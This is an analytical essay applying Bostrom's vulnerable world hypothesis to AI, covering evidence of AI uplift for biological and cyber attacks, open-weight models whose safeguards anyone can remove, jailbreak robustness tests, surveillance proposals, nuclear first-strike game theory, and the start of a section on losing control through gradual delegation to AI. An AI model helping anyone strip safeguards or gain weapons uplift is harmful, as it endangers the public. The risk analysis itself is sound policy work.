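Energy accounts for little of the cost of a real bomb. Nielsen (2023) calculated in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that a kiloton's worth of electricity would cost roughly 50,000 dollars. The difficulty of getting the right material has been the main protection for cities against small groups, and nobody in 1933 could have known how difficult that would be.

### How few people it takes

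A weapon can be harder to use and still create a Type-1 vulnerability if each use does more damage. Bostrom compares three cases. If anyone could make a portable hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, the world would clearly be vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one bulky device of a few kilotons, it might not be, because most cities would probably escape. But if those five people could instead spend the year making a biological agent that kills billions after a single release, the world would be vulnerable again. Only one group would have to succeed, and Bostrom expects that one would within a few years. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

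Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", people whom no threat of punishment would deter from mass destruction. In a world of about 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000. His threshold for devastation, 15 per cent of the population, is 1.2 billion deaths. The 8,000 would reach it if each killed 150,000 people, roughly the population of a small city, and they would not have to cooperate or even know of one another. They could have different motives, such as ideology, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity. Bostrom adds that the first attack would give other people the idea.

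Where a single attack is enough, what matters most is how many people are able to carry it out. If *N* people have the ability and each has a chance *p* of being willing, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at one in a million, the results are:

| People with the ability | Expected number willing | Chance that at least one is willing |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
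| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.9% |

So if a technology spreads from 100,000 specialists to 10 million graduates, the danger goes from unlikely to almost certain, even if nobody becomes more malicious. These numbers are only illustrative, because one in a million is Bostrom's guess and the calculation assumes that skilled people are as likely to be willing as anyone else. Many willing people would also fail or be too disorganized to try.

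Bostrom thinks that even if governments halved the residual, for example by treating mental illness or countering extremism, Type-1 risk would fall by only about 5 or 10 per cent. His reason is that nobody knows how destructive a future weapon would be. If it lets an average person kill at least a million people, it may be about as likely to let that person kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone.

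A short calculation gives a figure in his range. Suppose there are 8,000 willing attackers, and the number required for devastation is equally likely to fall within each of the roughly 13 doublings from 1 to 8,000. Halving the number of attackers to 4,000 helps only if devastation requires more than 4,000, which has a probability of one in 13, or about 8 per cent. On the same assumptions, a government would have to stop about 99 of every 100 attackers to halve the risk.

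The calculation doesn't apply to a weapon that few people can use. In the table's second row, halving the share of willing people cuts the chance of an attack from about 10 per cent to 5. Bostrom acknowledges that a new biological weapon might at first require the skills and equipment of one kind of laboratory, and that screening job applicants there more closely could then appreciably reduce the risk for a few years. This early period is what matters for AI, because AI could shorten it.

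### How far AI has lowered the barrier

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested advanced models since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released up to that October. The best of these models beat a baseline of PhD-level experts by up to 60 per cent on open-ended biology questions. In one experiment, people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

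Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* described this as making success almost five times more likely, but odds and likelihood are different. If 20 per cent of people succeeded with the internet alone, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54 per cent succeeded with a model, which would still be a large effect but less than three times as many people.

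Writing a protocol is also easier than carrying it out. Transformer quotes AISI's finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. But in a randomized trial of 153 novices attempting laboratory tasks, Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant overall benefit from access to models (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is compatible with either no benefit or a substantial one, and models have improved since the trial.

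Results from other tests are also mixed. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* found that AI agents consistently matched or beat biologists with PhDs on well-documented technical procedures, but performed less consistently on work that required creativity. Models seem to have greatly lowered the knowledge barrier, but their effect on practical skill is less certain.

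In cyber security, AISI found that models could complete apprentice-level tasks half the time in 2025, up from just over a tenth of the time in early 2024. In 2025 it tested the first model able to complete tasks that usually require ten years' experience. By February 2026, it estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80 per cent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Newer models then exceeded that trend. By the spring, AISI had seen two models complete one of its multi-step simulated attacks.

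None of these results meets Bostrom's threshold. Many people can now get help with cyber attacks, but the attacks would count as devastation only if they did harm comparable to more than a billion deaths. When AISI published its comparison of open and closed models in July 2026, its simulated networks also lacked active defenders. Biology is the stronger candidate, because one release could conceivably be enough. But to establish that the world is already vulnerable, someone would have to show both that a sufficiently destructive agent is possible and that small groups could make and release it. The tests cover separate steps, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) points out that they are controlled tests rather than observations of real use. They are evidence that *N* is growing, but they don't establish how large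 it is.

The economist Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), doubted that technology was making small groups more dangerous. He had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for guns, bombs, germs, hacking or anything similar. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who had plotted the lethality of weapons through history and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do. Lethality rose extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

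This is a good reason not to assume that the trend exists, but a weaker reason to expect that it never will, because AI might replace some of the support team. A long safe record can also mislead. Nielsen imagines a planet with magnesium sand and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, where fire is almost unknown. Its inhabitants would have no reason to fear fire until they understood enough chemistry to start one, and that fire could then spread across the planet. He hasn't checked the chemistry in detail, but the example shows how directed research could produce a weapon that had never appeared by chance.

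### Why the ability spreads and defences lag

Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked whether dangerous capabilities spread easily. With AI they do, partly because of the incentives of scientists and companies.

Scientists have strong reasons to publish, including the credit they gain for being first. Bostrom notes that a researcher rejected by one journal can go to another or post the result online. He calls past attempts at scientific self-censorship half-hearted and apparently ineffectual, though he admits that nobody would have heard of the successful ones. The dispute over whether to publish avian flu research may have drawn more attention to the results than publication would have. Restraint is also more likely to fail as the number of researchers grows. If a hundred researchers each have a 2 per cent chance of publishing something dangerous, the chance that at least one does so is 87 per cent, even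 though nearly all of them think it unwise.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, spread abilities in a similar way. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task at advertised prices, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Users value open models because they can keep their data private, adapt the model and rely on it not to change, so developers have commercial reasons to offer them. But a developer can't withdraw a model after releasing it, and anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards.

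The counterfactual test shows fairly clearly that a frontier lab that keeps its weights private mostly just delays the release of a comparable open model. The recent gap between closed and open models suggests that someone else will release one within months. AISI cautions that this gap might not stay the same, since open models may not reproduce the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

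Defenders could use that time, but they have too little reason to. Nielsen observes that markets supply too little of many kinds of safety because they are close to being public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay. Someone who installs better air filtration in a public building protects visitors who will never pay for it, as well as everyone those visitors would have infected. Nielsen suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others, perhaps including an "AI danger tax", though he notes that it is difficult to charge for harm that hasn't happened yet.

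The structural perspective adds more to the explanation while a dangerous technology is still spreading than after it has spread. In Bostrom's nuclear example, it mostly fills in the history. Once everyone knows how to make the bomb, the attacks follow from physics and the variety of human motives. The attackers don't share an incentive that a legislature could change, and better publication norms would only have delayed the discovery. The ability to carry out AI-assisted attacks, by contrast, is still spreading. How many people can do serious harm in five years depends partly on what companies release and what scientists publish, and whether the harm amounts to devastation depends partly on what defenders build. Incentives affect all of these, so for now the structural perspective helps explain the danger. It would add less each year if a truly easy weapon became common.

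### Watching everyone

If a Type-1 vulnerability emerged, Bostrom thinks states might need to watch people closely enough to catch anyone who began preparing an attack. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom deliberately gave the tag an Orwellian name as a reminder of the other ways it could be used.

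Bostrom calculates that states could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to around 140 US dollars per person per year. This figure is a condition, not an estimate of the system's cost. For the 2019 world population, it comes to about 1.1 trillion dollars a year, slightly over 1 per cent of world output at market exchange rates and under 1 per cent after adjusting for purchasing power. He thinks the system would plausibly pay for itself at that price by preventing ordinary crime.

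The main obstacle is probably accuracy rather than money. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. To catch every plotter without exceeding that ratio, the system could wrongly flag at most one person in 10,000. That standard is demanding because there are hardly any past examples of the behaviour the software would have to recognize.

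Another difficulty is that a reliable Panopticon would take many years to build, while a blogger might explain how to misuse a laboratory's result a week after it was published. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He concedes that this would make oppression more likely, because a future government could switch it on. Designers might reduce that danger by requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone could use the system. He also argues that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis, which is possible but would be hard to verify beforehand.

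In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković objects that surveillance could create the people it is meant to stop. Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, comes to despise humanity after seeing Red Guards beat her father to death, and she invites aliens to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, the people who want to destroy civilization. Growing surveillance could then produce more of them, which would seem to justify more surveillance.

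Ćirković's main illustration is fictional, and he gives no estimate of the effect's size. Bostrom's reasoning about halving the residual also applies to doubling it. Where a weapon is easy to use, doubling the residual would add only about 8 per cent to the risk, so the vicious circle would have to multiply the residual many times over to matter much, and the deradicalization that Ćirković recommends would achieve little. The vicious circle and deradicalization both matter far more while few people have the ability, because doubling the number of willing specialists then nearly doubles the danger. Surveillance would therefore be especially unwise if it alienated virologists.

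Bostrom says almost nothing about the disadvantages of stronger governance, partly on the grounds that they are already well known. Hanson objects that anyone who looks for new advantages in extreme future scenarios should look for new disadvantages there too. He cites the legal warning that "bad cases make bad law", and worries that existing governments handle extreme scenarios especially badly. His objection seems right. If the case for a surveillance state rests on an unlikely weapon that nothing else could stop, it should also take into account the unlikely tyranny that could not last without such a state. Bostrom's article discusses only the weapon at any length.

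Nielsen is also wary, and mentions the Stasi and the Gulag, but he doesn't reject all surveillance. He writes that Apple knows more about him than the Stasi knew about most citizens, and he is surprised that large technology companies have done so little harm with what they know. Unlike the Stasi, though, Apple cannot imprison anyone. Nielsen asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance" that detects catastrophic threats while protecting liberty at least as well as today's laws do. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, only some of them mathematical. He is hopeful because most existing systems have had little outside oversight or competition, so there are obvious improvements to try, but he leaves the design for later work.

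### Narrower measures

Bostrom suggests that it might be prudent to start with partial measures, several of which limit access. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who do certain kinds of work, and suppliers could find out more about their customers. Instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine, governments could confine synthesis to a few closely monitored providers, who could screen orders. This would help even against an attacker with an excellent AI model, who would still need the physical material. However, the restriction would only be as strong as it is in the least careful country. Bostrom notes that existing controls on dangerous pathogens lack global coordination, so a malicious buyer can look for a supplier where controls are weaker. These controls also focus on samples of organisms, although information is increasingly the greater worry.

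The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, wants to control some of that information. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), it proposes that developers sort specialized biological tools by risk and verify the people who use the riskier ones. Coding agents may undermine this approach. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black explain that biosecurity experts used to separate chatbots, which help novices, from specialized tools, which help experts do new things. A capable coding agent could help someone modify or build a specialized tool. In October 2026, AISI published tests of whether agents could recreate such tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to the original software protects much less.

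Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text on dual-use biology from language models' training data. The models kept their general abilities and resisted attempts to retrain them on the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text. AISI found filtering effective in open-weight protein models, but not necessarily durable against further training. For closed models, AISI reported that one model took 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier, at least for some kinds of malicious request. It still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

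These measures would not stop 99 attackers in 100 if a weapon were easy to make. They are better suited to the present, when they can keep down the number of people able to make such a weapon and give defences time to develop. Ćirković would like governments to go further and map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers could leave the black balls in the urn. But a good map of catastrophic weapons would also help anyone who wanted to build them, and Bostrom warns that even risk assessment can spread dangerous information.

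Defensive technology partly avoids that problem, because much of it works even if nobody has predicted the attacker or the exact weapon. Bostrom recommends outbreak monitoring, stronger public health systems and better air filtration. A defence that cuts the deaths from each attack a hundredfold prevents as many deaths as stopping 99 attackers in 100, without requiring anyone to wear a camera. Nielsen compares this to fire, which is much less dangerous in a society with fire-resistant materials, fire brigades and building laws. Not every weapon will have an affordable defence, and Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons may never have one.

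Defenders in cyber security have a head start, since they can use the best closed models before comparable open ones appear. AISI describes the recent gap of four to seven months as a short window in which to prepare. It cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which has urged organizations to invest in basic security and use AI in their defences. That advice is sensible whether or not the world is vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, and so are most defences against disease. The Panopticon is worth its dangers only if a Type-1 weapon arrives, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not show that one has.

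## Nuclear first strikes, an example both accounts use

There may never be an affordable defence against nuclear weapons, so states that fear them have relied on the threat of retaliation. Both founding texts discuss what would happen if new technology weakened that threat.

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from acting by convincing it that the action would bring it too much harm or would be too unlikely to succeed. Between nuclear states, it depends on a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, the policy analysts Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy said a rival could remove that ability by destroying every weapon at once, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or building missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived an attack.

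A government that expects to lose its weapons has a reason to use them early. Its rival knows this and so has a reason to strike earlier still. Strategists call this crisis instability. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a stable situation as one in which two states that both want to avoid war feel no pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. They may still fight, but only if at least one of them deliberately chooses war.

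### Two versions of the danger

Bostrom starts with the Cold War. Until the mid-1960s, American war plans put much more emphasis on destroying the Soviet arsenal first in a crisis than later plans did. Then both superpowers acquired reasonably secure second-strike forces. Missile submarines helped most because an attacker was unlikely to find them all. Other ways to protect the ability to retaliate had drawbacks. The United States briefly kept nuclear bombers in the air around the clock, which was expensive and made an accidental or unauthorized attack more likely. Enough hardened missile silos could also have guaranteed one side's ability to retaliate, but an arsenal that large might have let that side disarm the other.

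In his "safe first strike" thought experiment, Bostrom imagines that submarines are easy to track and nuclear weapons are more fragile, so that one explosion destroys other weapons over a wider area. Launches are also so hard to detect that neither side can fire back on warning. Whichever side struck first would survive relatively unscathed, or at least believe it would, and mutual fear could easily start an all-out war. Bostrom uses this scenario to illustrate a Type-2a vulnerability, since destroying a city is no easier than in the real world, but governments have a stronger reason to do it.

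Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a similar danger from AI. Better collection and processing of data might let some states track missiles, submarines and command systems closely enough to destroy them. Even a government with purely defensive aims might then escalate first in a crisis. AI would then have raised the risk of nuclear war, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. They wrote in 2019 that it remained to be seen how plausible this was.

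### A game with two states

Suppose two nuclear states are in a crisis, and each must decide whether to wait or strike. If both wait, the crisis passes and each scores 0. A state that suffers a first strike loses 100, whether or not it retaliates. The attacker has a probability *p* of disarming its victim. If it succeeds, it gains 10, the value it places on being rid of its rival. If it fails, the victim retaliates and the attacker loses 100. If both states decide to strike, each has an even chance of striking first.

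Striking a rival that waits is therefore worth 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*). When second-strike forces are secure, *p* might be 5 per cent, which makes the strike worth −94.5. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, since neither state gains by striking alone. If *p* rises to 95 per cent while both states' aims stay the same, the strike is worth +4.5, and whatever the other does, each state does better by striking. Both states strike once *p* passes about 91 per cent. At 95 per cent, each expects to lose nearly 48, although both would have had 0 if neither had struck.

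Restraint becomes fragile well before it collapses, because a government can't be sure that its rival will wait. The table shows how likely a rival's strike must seem before striking becomes the better choice. If *L* is the expected loss from striking a rival that waits, this threshold is 2*L*/(100 + *L*).

| Chance of disarming the rival (*p*) | Value of striking a rival that waits, with a prize of 10 | Fear needed to justify striking, with a prize of 10 | Fear needed with no prize |
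|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −94.5 | 97% | 97% |
| 50% | −45 | 62% | 67% |
| 80% | −12 | 21% | 33% |
| 90% | −1 | 2% | 18% |
| 95% | +4.5 | none | 10% |

The last column fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's defensively minded state. This state gains nothing from destroying its rival, but at 95 per cent it would strike if it thought there was a one in ten chance that its rival was about to strike. Each government also knows the other is making the same calculation, which gives both more to fear.

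In this game, *p* depends mainly on technology, but also on where a state keeps its weapons and how often it moves them. The loss of 100 reflects the destructive power of the arsenals. The prize and the level of fear depend mainly on the relationship between the states. Bostrom remarks that a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. If each state counted the other's destruction as a loss of 50 instead of a gain of 10, then even with *p* at 95 per cent, a government would strike only if it thought an attack at least 69 per cent likely.

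The division isn't exact, because better tracking gives a government more reason for fear, and technology can also enlarge the prize. Bostrom imagines manufacturing methods that make physical resources more valuable, so that conquest becomes profitable again. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how large a prize would have to be to justify striking a rival that waits. If the strike causes the attacker no loss and retaliation causes a loss of 100, the prize must exceed 100(1 − *p*)/*p*. This threshold falls from 1,900 when *p* is 5 per cent to a little over 5 when *p* is 95 per cent.

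The game also qualifies the assumption that one agent's restraint leaves the risk about the same. If *p* is 80 per cent and neither state wants the other destroyed, a government that convincingly renounces a first strike removes its rival's only reason to attack. If *p* is 95 per cent and there is a prize of 10, the same promise only makes it an easier target. In the first case, a single state could greatly reduce the risk if its rival believed the promise, but it is hardest to be believed during a crisis.

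### Whether AI is exposing the weapons

The best evidence against alarm is that missile submarines will probably remain hard to find. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the technologies that might reveal them, including quantum sensors and satellites. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, could improve detection. He expects gradual gains and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, reached a similar conclusion about the next 20 years and beyond. Seawater blocks most radar and light, submarines are becoming quieter, and a defender can add decoys and jamming to the ocean's noise. New sensors are also easier to install and maintain near home than across a distant ocean, so they help a state protect its own submarines more than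 hunt a rival's.

Some submarine fleets are safer than others. American submarines patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russia and China keep theirs in defended waters close to home, partly because American attack submarines can detect them more easily. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that from the 1960s to the 1980s the United States was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier and had to pass through narrow straits. So part of an arsenal can be exposed for years without a war, at least while the state has other weapons to retaliate with.

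Weapons on land are easier to find. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, models an American strike on China's missile silos, which outsiders have located in commercial satellite images. It concludes that China should not currently expect any of the silos to survive. Accurate missiles and ordinary satellites make them vulnerable, with or without advanced AI. Mobile launchers are harder to hit because they can move while the attacker is relaying their position and the missile is in flight.

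The hardest requirement is to destroy every weapon at once. Suppose a state has 10 submarines at sea and 50 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all 60 is only 55 per cent. The attacker would need a chance of about 99.84 per cent against each weapon to reach the 91 per cent at which restraint collapses in the game. This calculation probably overstates the defender's safety, since one breakthrough in tracking could expose many submarines together, and missile defences might stop a few surviving weapons.

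The political scientist James Fearon argues for broader scepticism in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organization RAND. He argues that even a superintelligent system could not reliably estimate a disarming strike's chance of success, because the strike would combine thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse against a real opponent. He adds that the defender could build decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks, or hide nuclear weapons near the attacker's cities. If submarines became easy to find in the oceans, the defender could move them into a large lake.

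In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that cost is the main reason no country has been able to carry out a disarming strike. He expects that AI-assisted research could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford dense constellations of satellites to look for submarines' wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Its rival, without comparable AI, would still pay the old prices for new missiles.

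Pimpale's figures support a weaker conclusion. In his example, a missile costs 1 million dollars and the interceptor that stops it costs 10 million, so the attacker has the advantage. He then supposes that the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to 100,000 dollars, but the tenfold reduction he forecasts would only make the two prices equal. Even a tenfold reduction looks difficult. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration make up between about half and two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, production costs would still have to fall by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths to make the total ten times smaller. He expects savings in production too, especially for military products with heavy paperwork, but he hasn't shown that they would be large enough. Sanchez's findings also count against the satellites, regardless of their cost.

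Sanchez and Stefanick could still be wrong if AI speeds up research much more than they expect. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine AI making undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. Navies would face a century's progress in a decade, while building submarines meant to serve for many decades. They offer this as a thought experiment, and it assumes the speed-up without giving evidence for it. Asia Times reports a forecast of transparent oceans by the mid-2030s, and Chinese articles about a system that would cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. Two British analysts it cites point out that such a system would need many connected layers of sensors. None of this shows that *p* is high today for a country with a well-protected submarine fleet. China has more reason to worry than the United States.

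### What fear does first

Governments may respond to a feared capability long before anyone has it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's technology. Fearon doubts that any leader would calmly plan a disarming strike, and thinks mutual fear in an intense crisis is the more likely danger. The middle rows of the table show this situation, in which neither state wants a war but moderate suspicion is enough to start one.

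The precautions can be dangerous too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that states worried about their second-strike forces would move towards hair-trigger alert and take more ambiguous signs of attack seriously. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a computer's report of incoming American missiles was false. A government that expects to lose its missiles within minutes may not give an officer time to question such a report, or may replace the officer with a computer. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states less confident in their ability to retaliate are more likely to take risks with AI in their nuclear systems. This mechanism answers both of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's questions, because AI makes the strategic situation more frightening and that fear leads governments to use AI less carefully.

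States can also respond by building new weapons. Fearon suggests that America's missile defences and its withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to avoid those defences. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that China's arsenal is on course to grow from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. They don't attribute that growth to AI, and China had other reasons to expand.

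Some precautions, however, help both sides. A state that makes its submarines quieter lowers its rival's chance of a successful first strike without raising its own. It can do this without a treaty or trust in its rival. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, find that new technologies may help an attacker search for targets, but may also help states deceive the attacker and keep their communications working. By contrast, a state that builds more accurate silo-based missiles may protect itself by threatening its rival.

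### An authority that could compel states

Bostrom's remedy for the severe case is an authority that can override national governments. He considers the solution trivial once effective global governance exists. The authority would order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and would inspect as intrusively as necessary. It might keep some weapons in case a state secretly rearmed. For the purposes of the vulnerable world hypothesis, a single superpower would also suffice if it were dominant enough to impose a settlement in an emergency, even by methods that were not fully legitimate.

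Such an authority would be hard to create. Fearon notes that North Korea has about 7 per cent of the US population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. An authority that wanted to compel nuclear states would therefore need either their consent or the ability to disarm them in a safe first strike. A superpower approaching that ability would give its rivals a reason to act before it got there, so trying to prevent war through dominance could start one. Pimpale lists attacks on data centres among the options open to a state that is falling behind.

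Bostrom notes that a global authority could reduce useful competition among states, and that its distance from ordinary people might make it less legitimate and more prone to bureaucratic decay. Its great advantage is that it could reliably hold states to an agreement after they had changed their minds.

Stronger policing inside each country is no substitute for global governance, because a government with perfect control over its citizens can still launch its own missiles. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on modern governments' power to tax, conscript and spread propaganda, so better surveillance could worsen conflict between states. It might also make arms agreements easier to verify, but he finds it equally plausible that the net effect would be harmful unless states had a reliable way to settle their disputes. The surveillance in his programme, meant to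 stop Type-1 attackers, could therefore aggravate a Type-2a vulnerability if it arrived well before global governance.

### Negotiated restraint

Zwetsloot and Dafoe look to agreements that rivals make for their own benefit. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. A defence that could stop a weakened retaliation would make a first strike safer for the attacker, so the treaty helped to keep *p* low without requiring either government to like the other or give up its weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes it as one of several agreements that grew out of the instability of the arms race. The Montreal Protocol is a looser precedent because it dealt with many producers who each damaged the ozone layer a little, a problem closer to Type-2b.

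What a treaty limits matters as much as the size of the reduction. In the earlier example, cutting the defender's 60 weapons to 10 would raise the chance of a successful disarming strike from 55 to 90 per cent, if the attacker could track weapons as well as before. Partial disarmament can therefore make a first strike more tempting. Limits on interceptors or on submarine hunting avoid this problem.

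Such agreements don't last by themselves. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and New START, which capped American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) reports that by September the American government had failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China on a successor. Bostrom draws a more pessimistic lesson from the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that they could be annihilated, and they could have saved trillions of dollars by disarming, yet decades of effort produced only limited cuts. He doubts that a greater danger would reliably produce more cooperation, because a new technology might also strengthen the incentives to cheat or leave too little time to negotiate.

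Pimpale adds that a country with a large AI lead has no incentive to sign a treaty that helps only its rival. That goes too far, because the leading country gains something from reassuring a frightened rival that might otherwise launch on a false alarm and hit it. Whether it gains enough to sign depends on how much its leaders value dominance and how seriously they take the risk that the rival panics.

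Monitoring is another obstacle. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are so similar and entangled that inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes computing hardware that might let a state prove its AI work won't undermine others' nuclear deterrents. But a nuclear agreement could limit the interceptors and satellite constellations that a disarming strike would require, rather than AI itself, and these are much easier to count than software. Limiting satellites would involve a tradeoff, though. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* explains that satellites can verify treaties by counting missiles, but that up-to-the-minute images of mobile launchers could weaken deterrence.

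Smaller steps are possible in the meantime. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Kimball considers this principle necessary but insufficient because states have no shared definitions or means of enforcing it. He also wants states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. That would give leaders more time to recognize a false alarm, but a state will accept it only if it expects its weapons to survive an attack while it waits.

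### How much has to change

Bostrom explains this danger in almost the same way as Zwetsloot and Dafoe, but they differ over how much of the situation has to change. A treaty on missile defence tries to keep the first-strike advantage small while leaving the rivals armed and sovereign, whereas Bostrom's global authority takes the decision to strike away from them.

The difference arises partly because the two accounts define success differently. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year and a set of agreements halves it. Over a century, the chance of at least one war falls from 63 per cent to 39. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who value even temporary relief, could reasonably call that a major achievement. Bostrom would still consider the risk of devastation far too high. But as long as submarines remain hard to find, states can keep lowering the yearly risk without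 first creating a power able to disarm them all.

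## Many small decisions to hand work over to AI

In Bostrom's Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do slight damage that adds up to a disaster none of them could cause alone, whereas a single government could start a nuclear war. Several accounts of how humanity might lose control of its future to AI roughly fit the Type-2b pattern. In these accounts, firms and public agencies hand AI one task after another, each for a sensible reason, until people no longer have much say over their future.

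### Worse global warming

Bostrom illustrates Type-2b with a climate so sensitive to greenhouse gases that the world faces warming of 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. He adds that fossil fuels might have been more abundant and clean energy more expensive. Temperatures might also have barely changed while the gases built up, then jumped abruptly. People in that world would together ruin civilization by driving cars and cutting down trees for the same reasons as people in ours.

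Bostrom then imagines that almost anyone can take some action that saves them a fraction *X* of their annual income, and that civilization is devastated if half the world's people take it. If *X* is zero, few people will bother. He thinks a small *X*, perhaps less than 1 per cent, would be enough to tempt half the population. For someone who earns 40,000 dollars a year, 1 per cent is 400 dollars.

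Each person does far more harm than they gain. Suppose devastation means world output falls by half. Half the population has then destroyed half the world's income, so each person who acted has destroyed, on average, one average income a year. An average earner who acted to gain 1 per cent of their income caused about a hundred times as much harm as they gained. But the harm is spread over 8 billion people, so hardly any of it falls on the person who caused it.

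One remedy would be to make people more altruistic. Suppose a campaign succeeded so well that it took a saving of 2 per cent, instead of 1, to tempt half the population. The campaign would prevent devastation only if the action saved between 1 and 2 per cent, since smaller savings were never dangerous and larger ones would still tempt enough people. If the saving is equally likely to fall within each doubling from 1 to 64 per cent, the campaign would prevent one dangerous case in six. That is a small benefit from doubling the altruism of billions of people, which would be difficult because advertisers, religions, schools and political movements already compete to influence them.

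A tax reduces what people gain from the action, so it can work even if nobody becomes kinder. If the action saves 5 per cent of income, a tax of 4.5 per cent leaves a gain of half a per cent, which tempts too few people to matter. The difficulty is getting enough countries to impose the tax. Bostrom points out that perfect surveillance would let a state enforce any environmental rule it chose, but would not make other states adopt the rule.

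### How people might lose control

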